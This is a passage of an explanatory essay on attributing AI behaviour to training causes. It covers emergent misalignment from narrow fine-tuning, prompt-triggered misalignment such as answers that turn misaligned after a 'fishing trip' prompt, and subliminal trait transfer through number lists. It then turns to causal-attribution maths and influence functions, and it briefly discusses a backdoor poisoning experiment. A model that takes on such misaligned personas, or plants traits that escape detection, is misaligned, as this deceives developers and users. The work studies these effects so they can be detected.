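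A developer can easily miss misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer like Python code. A company that ran only the standard questions on such a model could find almost nothing and have no reason to suspect its data.

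### How widely the effect holds

Training on insecure code can make a model misaligned, but it does not do so in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two became significantly more misaligned both times, and both were very large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B did so in one run but not the other, with the same data and settings. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment in all four models it tested, which is compatible with larger models being more susceptible, since its open models had 235 and 397 billion parameters.

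Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour and that training only had to make it more active.

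Researchers do not yet agree on why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues support the idea that it brings out a "misaligned persona", a character the model learned about in pretraining. They found internal features linked to such characters, and some of their reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, connected similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination, which would make pretraining data a partial source of the misalignment. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment in which models pretrained on four different versions of the data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

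A model can fit the insecure examples with a narrow rule (write bad code and otherwise behave as before) or a broad one (behave badly in general). Another explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) credits to Soligo and colleagues, is that the broad rule is easier to induce. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises it, the broad rule is more stable, has a lower loss and draws on patterns that had more influence in pretraining. The narrow rule needs an exception for everything that isn't code, and nothing in the training data teaches that exception.

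Schreiber and Goldstein point instead to the length of training. In one run, a model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of the skill. If they are right, a developer's choice of when to stop training matters as much as the choice of data.

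*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that these explanations are hard to compare because each rests on different models, data and tests. Its benchmark applies one procedure to eight models and 13 datasets, and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ substantially in what they did wrong. The usual single rate may therefore combine effects with different causes.

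Reversing the effect was also less simple than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with only a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly quick recoveries in its own experiments but traced most of them to the length of the responses in the training data. After the lengths were evened out, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

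Emergent misalignment is more direct evidence than the goblin example that behaviour can come from training data, because replacing the insecure code with secure code removes the effect. But the same dataset changed some models and not others, so the effect also depends on the model, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. Reading the dataset would not have revealed the problem, because it contains thousands of pieces of flawed code and nothing about Nazis.

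### Traits passed on through numbers

A reader who knew about security could at least see that something was wrong with the insecure dataset. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model can also acquire a trait from data in which nothing looks wrong.

The main experiment used a teacher and a student, as in distillation. The teacher was a model instructed in its system prompt to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers, such as one beginning 378, 232, 489, and removed every response that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining responses. After fine-tuning, the student was more likely to say owls when asked for its favourite animal.

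Several groups have since repeated the experiment with other animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, measured how often a Qwen model mentioned wolves when asked about its favourite animal. In the most favourable setting, training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves raised the rate from 8.9% to 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues found that code and written reasoning can also carry traits, and that the traits can include misalignment.

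The numbers contain a signal that a person would not recognise. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher produced each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three small models from the Pythia family, the random lists kept 40 to 92% of the original effect, apparently because the teacher's preference had made some numbers slightly more common. In the OLMo family, the random lists kept only 5 to 36%, and earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. The signal must therefore take different forms in different models.

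Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for how a preference passes from teacher to student through numbers. A system prompt about loving cats affects the teacher in roughly the same way as adding one fixed set of values to its intermediate calculations. This shift makes the teacher favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers ends up with a similar shift, and therefore also favours cats. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for cats.

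### Why the starting model matters

If the same shift has to affect both numbers and cats in the same way, the teacher and student models must be built alike. Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer worked when the two started from the same model and failed when they didn't, and they gave a mathematical proof for a simplified case.

Suppose that both models start with the weights θ₀, and that a small amount of training on the trait moves the teacher's weights to θ₀ + Δ. Take an input that has nothing to do with the trait, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the square of that difference, its weights change by

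δ ≈ ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · δ ≈ η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs on the input differ. If the teacher got to its new weights by a training step that improved it on the trait, the student's step improves the student on the trait too, whatever the input was about.

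When the starting weights differ, the gap between the two outputs comes mostly from that difference rather than from Δ. The two factors then don't combine into a square, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The same thing happens in a toy experiment where researchers train a small network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits and give it extra outputs that play no part in the task. A second network, the student, then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise, and never sees a digit or a label. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, report that the student can then classify digits much better than chance, but only if it started with the same weights as the teacher.

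The proof covers only the student's first step. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains, later steps start from other weights, and the student can learn to match the teacher's visible outputs while moving in directions unrelated to the trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured the direction of the steps in the digit experiment. About 78% pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition, but the average agreement with that direction was close to zero. The small effects of many steps added up to an average accuracy of 55%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

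Transfer between different models is still possible without the guarantee. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of Pythia models and counted the students that developed a stronger preference than every control student, which had been trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% did, with a median of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect is strongest with a shared base model, though there is decent evidence of weaker transfer without one. In other studies, some of the apparent transfer between models came from faint hints of the preference left in the text, which careful readers could often find.

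### How fragile the transfer is

Although Nief and colleagues saw a strong effect with wolves, they doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes traits from one model to another. They call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When the training prompt identified the model as Qwen, the student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

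The claim about LoRA now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights. The dependence on matching prompts has more support and resembles the hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found. Some preferences also fail to transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on a Qwen model. For four of them, including raccoons and giraffes, neither adding the shift directly nor training on the teacher's numbers made the model favour the animal.

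Other training methods may carry traits more reliably. Tang and colleagues also tried distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token. They screened the text for the animal, but the student still picked up the preference, and with less training than the number lists needed. A teacher's visible behaviour did not fully predict what it passed on. In one comparison, two teachers learned the same preference, one from documents that stated it at the beginning and the other from documents that stated it at the end. They were about equally biased when asked, but the first teacher passed on much less of the preference.

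In subliminal learning, the data is the immediate cause of the student's trait, as the controls with unbiased numbers show, but the trait originates in the teacher and in whatever gave the teacher that trait. The student's developer may have chosen the data carefully, filtered it and read every line without noticing the trait. To find the source, an investigator would need to know which model wrote the numbers, whether it shared a base model with the student, and what instructions or training it had received beforehand.

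## Dividing a behaviour among its causes

In most of the subliminal learning experiments, the student's preference for owls depended on both the teacher's numbers and the shared starting weights. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because neither has much effect without the other.

### Effects that do not add up

The counterfactual effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Y(1) is the outcome with the cause and Y(0) the outcome without it, the effect is

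τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Developers can observe how a model behaves after training with a suspected cause, but not how that same model would have behaved without it. They can estimate this by training again without the suspected cause, although they may need several runs, because the same data and settings can produce different models.

Suppose a chatbot has a verbal tic, like ChatGPT's goblins, with two suspected causes: a reward signal, R, that favours the tic, and a set of reused answers, D, that contain it. The table gives invented figures for how many of the chatbot's answers contain the tic under two assumptions about how the causes combine.

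| Causes present in training | If both are needed | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| R only | 4% | 20% |
| D only | 3% | 20% |
| R and D | 20% | 20% |

If both causes are needed, removing R cuts the rate from 20% to 3%, or 17 percentage points, and removing D cuts it from 20% to 4%, or 16 points. These effects total 33 points, but the tic rose by only 19. Starting from the clean model does not help either. R on its own adds 3 points and D on its own adds 2, which leaves 14 points of the rise unexplained. Those 14 points are the interaction between the causes, the part of the rise that occurs only when both are present:

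20 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 14.

Removing either cause gets rid of all 14 points, so adding the effects of the two removals counts those points twice. The developer could truthfully report that removing the reward would eliminate 85% of the tic and that removing the data would eliminate 80%. Although these figures are not shares of a whole, both help the developer decide what to repair.

If R and D are each enough to cause the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, while removing both brings its rate down to 1%. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. An engineer who removed one cause at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any effect. OpenAI could have had this problem with the goblins, since a model trained without the original reward might still have learned them from reused answers.

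Training stages probably interact, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already gives at least occasionally. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyses this effect in a simplified learner. The learner is rarely rewarded while its accuracy is low, so reinforcement learning stalls at first and then improves quickly. Longer fine-tuning beforehand lowered the final error, and after only a little fine-tuning, the result depended strongly on the quality of pretraining. The benefit of reinforcement learning for this learner therefore depends on the earlier stages.

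*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) measured an interaction directly, using small models and artificial tasks that had two variants. After pretraining, the researchers taught the models to follow variant 1 everywhere, then retrained them to follow variant 2 in one area. Variant 2 spread further to other areas when pretraining had included more of it. Its spread, relative to its strength in the retrained area, rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. According to the paper, the same experiment on large language models would take too much computing power, because each mixture of pretraining data would require training a new model from scratch. For pretraining, then, developers can rarely fill in even a four-row table like the one above.

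### Shares that add up

Dividing a bill or a bonus requires shares that sum to the total. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation, provides such shares. Each cause's share is the change in the rate when that cause is added to those already present, averaged over every possible order of adding the causes one at a time.

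If both causes are needed and R comes first, R adds 3 points and D then adds 16. If D comes first, D adds 2 and R then adds 17. Averaging the two orders gives R 10 points and D 9, which sum to the full 19. Each cause's share is its effect alone plus half of the interaction. If either cause is enough, whichever comes first adds 19 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 9.5 on average.

For n causes, the share of cause i is

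φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every combination of the other causes, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the rate when only those causes are present. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in S arrive before i. Two causes require four rates, but ten require 1,024, and each rate means at least one training run.

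The four rates are facts about training, but how to divide the interaction between R and D is a convention. Dividing the interaction in proportion to what each cause does alone would give R a total of 11.4 points and D 7.6. These shares also sum to 19, and no further experiment could show whether R's true share is 10 or 11.4.

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it has properties people want in a fair division. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies rules for dividing blame among agents that make a series of decisions together. It restates a known result that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The shares must sum to the total, and equal contributors must get equal shares. Each contributor's share must also depend only on what it adds to each combination of the others, and must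 never fall when those amounts rise.

The Shapley value also lacks some properties that seem just as reasonable. For example, one might want no cause to get more blame than its removal would have prevented. If either R or D is enough to produce the whole rise, the Shapley value gives R 9.5 points, although removing R alone would have prevented nothing. But a method that met this condition would give both causes zero and leave the whole rise unexplained.

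The Shapley value can also penalise an improvement. Suppose that both causes are needed and the developer softens the reward, R. The final rate falls from 20% to 18%, but the rate that the reward would produce on its own rises from 4% to 10%. R's share then rises from 10 points to 12, because the average includes R's effect on its own. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider this a serious defect in a rule meant to encourage better behaviour.

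They also examined the Banzhaf index, which gives every combination of the other causes equal weight. With two causes it matches the Shapley value, but with more it can assign too much blame. If a tic rose by 19 points whenever any two of three causes were present, each cause would get 9.5 points, for a total of 28.5 points of blame for a 19-point rise. They proposed a rule that avoids some of these faults by assigning less blame overall. In their simulations, rules that assigned more blame in total were typically less reliable when the agents' behaviour was only partly known, as it would be for most investigators.

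Shapley shares also depend on how we list the causes. Suppose that either the reward or the data is enough to produce the behaviour, and that the reused answers come in two files, each sufficient alone. The reward and the data get 9.5 points each if we count the data as one cause. If we count the files separately, the reward and the two files get about 6.3 points each, so the reward's share falls although the training hasn't changed.

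The calculation also assumes that the rate depends only on which causes are present, not on when they acted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence against this. It compared language models trained on the same 500-million-token mix of synthetic data about AI behaviour, either during the last 9% of base-model training or during the final 1%. For base models, adding the data later changed the misalignment rate more. A single figure for "the effect of this data" would not show that difference.

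Some combinations of causes might also never arise in practice. Without the reward, for example, OpenAI would probably have had few goblin-filled answers to reuse as training data. To measure the data's effect without the reward, a developer would have to produce similar answers some other way, and would then be testing a training process that nobody had planned to use.

### What caused a particular outcome

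Often the question is only whether something caused a particular outcome, not how much it contributed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causes, such as "this man's smoking caused his cancer". The usual legal test for an actual cause is whether the outcome would have occurred without it. R and D each pass this test if both are needed for the tic, but if either is enough on its own, each fails and the tic seems to have no cause.

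The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way round this. They describe a situation with variables and equations, and let an investigator apply the but-for test after changing some of the other variables or holding them fixed. To use the method here, we have to decide what counts as having the tic. Let G be 1 if more than 10% of a chatbot's answers contain it and 0 otherwise, and let R and D each be 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. G is then the smaller of R and D if both causes are needed, and the larger if either is enough.

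Under the original definition, R can be a cause of the tic even if R or D alone would be enough to produce it. If D is set to 0, the tic depends on R, and the same argument makes D a cause. Halpern's modified definition is stricter because it lets an investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. D was actually present, and while it stays present, removing R does not remove the tic. The cause is therefore R and D together, and each is only part of a cause. Halpern illustrates this with a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. He considers it an advantage of the modified definition that it can distinguish a fire that needed both from one that either would have started.

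The definition also handles cases in which one sufficient cause acts before another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. Once the equations include which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause under the definition and Billy's is not.

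Something similar could happen in training. The reward might bring the tic to 20% before the developer adds the reused answers, which then have no further effect. The four final rates would be the same as if the two causes had acted together, and only copies of the model saved during training would show that the reward had brought the tic to 20% on its own.

The answer depends on the variables and equations that the investigator picks. Halpern and Pearl state in *Causes and Explanations* that two closely related models of the same situation can differ on whether one event caused another. For the chatbot that needs both causes, changing the threshold is enough to change the answer, even though the rates stay the same. With a threshold of 10%, R and D are both but-for causes of the tic. With a threshold of 2%, either alone would have been enough, so neither is a but-for cause. At 3.5%, R alone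 would have been enough but D alone would not, so R is the only but-for cause.

*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this makes judgements about actual causes partly subjective, but argues that causation itself need not be wholly subjective. That seems fair for the chatbot, because the effect of removing the reward on the tic's rate doesn't depend on how often people think a habit must occur to count as a tic. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. If every developer reuses old answers but few reward a playful style, people may blame the reward even though the two contributed equally.

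### Degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far only say whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the original version to allow degrees. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six has a degree of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

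If the tic requires both R and D, each has a degree of 1. If either is enough, the tic depends on one only after the other is removed, and needing that one change gives each a degree of 1/2. Degrees measure how close each cause was to being decisive. They are not shares, since they sum to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. If half a million approving clicks was the fewest that would have had the same effect, each of the million that passed the NESS test has a degree of only 1/500,001.

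Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what somebody believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the person considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose that before training, a developer thought there was an 80% chance that the reward was harmless, a 10% chance that it would cause the tic only together with the data, and a 10% chance that either would be enough. If the developer expected to use the reused answers anyway, the degree of blame for adding the reward is

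0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.15.

A developer who never considered the possibility would get zero blame. A court might object that the developer should have considered it, and the definition allows for this by letting us substitute the beliefs a competent person would have held. The definition still leaves out intentions and available alternatives, so Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a measure of moral responsibility.

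### Attributing behaviour to a training stage

These methods require knowing what would have happened under different conditions, and retraining a large model to find out can be too expensive. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of a whole training stage, such as a round of fine-tuning, from records of a single training run.

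They ask how the model's behaviour would differ if the updates in that stage had never happened. If training has K steps and ends with weights θ_K, the effect of stage S on the model's response to an input x is

τ_S = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K^(−S)),

where θ_K^(−S) are the weights that training would have reached without S, and γ is a score for the behaviour, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. This is a removal effect, like the 17 and 16 points in the invented example.

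To estimate it, they start with one update. The training record shows exactly how much that update changed the weights, so the immediate result of skipping it is known. But every later update would then start from slightly different weights and would itself be slightly different. In the simplest kind of training, a small difference w in the weights at step k becomes approximately

w_{k+1} ≈ (I − ηₖHₖ) wₖ

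at the next step. Here I is the identity matrix, ηₖ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and Hₖ is the curvature of the loss, a matrix that describes how the direction of the update changes as the weights change.

With a single weight, the matrices are ordinary numbers. Suppose skipping an update changes the weight by 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the curvature is 2, each later step multiplies the difference by 0.8, and after ten steps it has shrunk to about 0.001. If the curvature is −2, each step multiplies it by 1.2, and after ten steps it has grown to about 0.06. Later training can therefore erase or amplify the effect of an early update.

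The full method also tracks momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. It carries the difference to the end of training, then multiplies the result by the sensitivity of γ to the final weights. The long calculation through training doesn't depend on the input or behaviour being studied, so a developer can do it once and reuse the result for many questions about the same model.

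Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect of a stage by adding the estimated effects of its steps, which ignores interactions between those steps. Suppose R and D were two updates in the same stage and the method estimated the effect of each perfectly. It would put the effect of the stage at 33 points if both updates were needed, and at zero if either was enough. The correct answer is 19 points in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that their approximation may not be good enough when such effects are large.

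They also prove a limit on the error:

|τ_S − τ̂_S| ≤ (L_γ D_S² / 2) · exp[2ηΛ(K − min S)].

Here τ̂_S is the estimate, D_S is the combined size of the skipped updates, η is the largest learning rate, and K − min S is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Λ measures how strongly training can amplify small differences, and L_γ reflects how quickly the curvature changes and how sensitive the behaviour is to the weights. (The proof treats updates within a skipped stage slightly differently from the score itself, so strictly it covers only a stage with one update.)

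The limit on the error can grow very quickly because the number of remaining steps is in the exponent. If ηΛ were 0.001, the exponential factor would be about 7 with 1,000 steps to go and about 485 million with 10,000. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller, but beyond a certain point the limit is too large to be useful. It is more useful for late fine-tuning than for early pretraining, which is unfortunate because pretraining is the most expensive stage to repeat as a check.

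### How well stage scores match retraining

For models small enough to retrain, Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the actual effect of skipping a training stage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average correlation between the estimated and actual effects was about 0.95. The table gives the results for three harder tasks, each with three stages of training on different data.

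| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Finding enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that the method predicted very well which test examples the stage had affected more and which less. The estimated effects could still be the wrong size, because estimates that were all double the true values would correlate just as well. Accuracy improved for later stages with the photographs, as one might expect from the error bound, but the last X-ray stage had the worst result of the three.

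Even retraining required the researchers to decide what "without this stage" means. In the three-stage experiments, they restarted from the weights saved before the skipped stage and ran the remaining stages with momentum and the learning-rate schedule reset. When they skipped individual mislabelled updates on MNIST, they let the schedule continue as if nothing had been skipped. Both choices are sensible, but they measure slightly different effects.

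The scores can still guide an investigation. In CelebA, hair colour is linked to gender, so a model trained to recognise blonde hair may partly learn to recognise women. The researchers divided its training into ten stages and used the scores to find those that contributed most to this shortcut. The model's tendency to predict gender fell when they retrained it without the top two stages, and rose when they instead left out the stage with the most negative score. Retraining gives better evidence than the scores alone because it tests whether removing a stage has the predicted effect.

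An outside observer could not apply the method, because it needs the weights and momentum from throughout training, as well as the settings and the gradients, which give the direction of each update. Saving these records made training about three to six times slower for the image models, but only 10 to 20% slower for a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. Dividing Composer 2's behaviour between Moonshot's training and Cursor's would require such records from both companies. If only a few saved copies of the weights survive, an investigator would have to reconstruct what happened between them.

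Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model. The largest language model in the runtime tests had 410 million parameters, and the researchers trained fewer than a million added parameters. For a model with p parameters, the full matrix that carries a difference from one step to the next has 2p rows and 2p columns, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10²⁴ entries. Developers could save memory by treating each layer separately, but would then miss interactions between layers. The derivation also assumes stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas developers train most large language models with other algorithms, such as AdamW. Zhang and colleagues describe the use of their method on large models as an open question.

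They also warn that a high score does not prove that the team responsible for a stage was at fault. A fine-tuning team may have worked with data that others collected and labelled, and under deadlines and technical limits that others set. A company could also publish only the scores that favour it.

A stage score is least useful when the cause is spread throughout training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor attack, in which poisoned images teach a model to give a chosen label whenever it sees a certain trigger. When the poisoned images were concentrated in a few batches (the groups of examples used for each update), the scores clearly identified those batches. When every batch contained a mix of poisoned and clean images, the overall pattern of scores still showed signs of the attack, but the scores no longer separated harmful batches from harmless ones. For such cases, they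 recommend methods that score individual training examples.

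## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output, which a score for a whole training stage doesn't show. For instance, if a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, its developer may want to find and remove the documents that taught it this.

Ideally, the developer would train the model again without document i and measure the change in its behaviour:

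Δᵢ = f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ).

Here f is a score for the behaviour, such as the logarithm of the probability of the dangerous answer. θ are the weights after training on all the data, and θ₋ᵢ are the weights after training on all the data except i. Researchers call Δᵢ the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for a million documents would take a million training runs, so practical methods either estimate it or calculate something easier.

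### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much one observation affects an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. The method uses calculus to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, which avoids having to remove the example and retrain.

Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over N examples. If example i gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights become

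θ(ε) = argmin [(1/N) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ)],

where L(zⱼ, θ) is the loss on example j and "argmin" means the weights that make the bracket as small as possible. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

(1/N) Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇L, the gradient, lists the slope of the loss for each weight. This sum has to stay at zero as ε changes. Differentiating it at ε = 0 gives

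H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ),

where H is the curvature of the average loss. In words, extra weight on an example moves the model towards a lower loss on that example, and it moves the model further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

To get the effect on a behaviour, multiply this movement by the sensitivity of f to the weights. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/N, so

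Δᵢ ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ).

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the approximation is. Let the weight θ be a guess at the numbers 1, 2 and 9, with a loss of (θ − x)²/2 for each number x. The best guess is their mean, 4. The curvature is 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. If the behaviour is the guess itself, the estimated effect of removing 9 is −5/3, or −1.67. Without the 9, the mean is 1.5, so the true effect is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5.

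The estimate is too small because it assumes the curvature stays the same when 9 is removed, although 9 supplied a third of it. Dividing −1.67 by the remaining two thirds gives the correct value, −2.5. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with a thousand numbers it would be only 0.1%.

The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to estimate because, as with the reward and the reused answers, the separate effects don't add up to the joint one. Removing both 2 and 9 leaves a mean of 1, a change of −3. The separate estimates for the two numbers, +0.67 and −1.67, add up to −1, and even their exact individual effects, +1 and −2.5, add up to only −1.5.

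### What changes in a large network

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches one, and its loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case H has no usable inverse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leave-one-out effect is itself hard to determine, because retraining is so sensitive to chance. Changing the order of the examples may alter an output more than removing one document does.

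The usual way to make H invertible is to add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which replaces H with H + λI. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022) that such fixes also change what the formula estimates. The estimate is then closer to how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the example slightly worse while keeping its weights and other predictions near their current values. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a LessWrong forum post, reproduces a figure from their paper in which the estimates match the leave-one-out effect for linear regression but not for a small neural network. An influence score for a language model is therefore better evidence about the finished model than about how it was trained.

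Like the matrix in stage attribution, H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to calculate in full. The simplest approximation, gradient similarity, ignores curvature and checks whether the training example and the output push the weights in similar directions. K-FAC instead approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to about 34 million. The reduction assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs, which is only roughly true.

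In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. They read the highest-scoring training documents and observed that surface features often seemed to matter more than meaning, though the links between documents and outputs became more abstract in larger models. They could not tell from reading the documents whether those documents had caused the outputs.

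### Other ways to score examples

Trajectory methods avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. They start from the update in which the model saw an example and follow the consequences of skipping it through the rest of the run. In the simplest kind of training, and apart from a factor for the size of the batch, the effect of leaving example z out of step t is approximately

ηₜ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] ∇L(z, θₜ),

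where T is the final step. The bracket does the same work as in stage attribution, which also carries a small difference in the weights through later updates. A cheaper method called TracIn leaves the bracket out. It compares the gradients of the example and the output in several saved copies of the model and adds up the results.

A developer can also measure the effects of examples by retraining on random subsets of the data. In this approach, known as datamodels, the developer trains many models, records how each behaves, and fits

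f(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ_{i∈S} wᵢ,

where S is the subset used for a run. The coefficient wᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the behaviour on average. Because it comes from real training runs, it needs no assumptions about curvature, but the number of runs makes it impractical for a large language model.

Text matching searches for training examples without using the model. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in the training data that match parts of an output word for word.

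| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence approximations | Final weights and training examples | Gradients for every example, often with another pass to estimate curvature | Estimated effect of slightly reweighting each example |
| Training trajectory | Saved weights and, for the fuller methods, a complete training record | Gradients at many points in training | Estimated effect of skipping an example in that particular run |
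| Random subsets | Training data and the means to retrain | Many full training runs | Average effect of including each example |
| Text matching | Training data and the output | Building a searchable index | Similar or identical passages, with no estimate of their effect |

Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that ran influence methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four high-end chips. But that test scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens each, about 260,000 tokens in all, whereas developers pretrain large models on trillions. Scoring a whole pretraining collection still takes a lot of computation, and researchers often score only a sample, which may not include the document they are looking for.

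### Two ways to check a score

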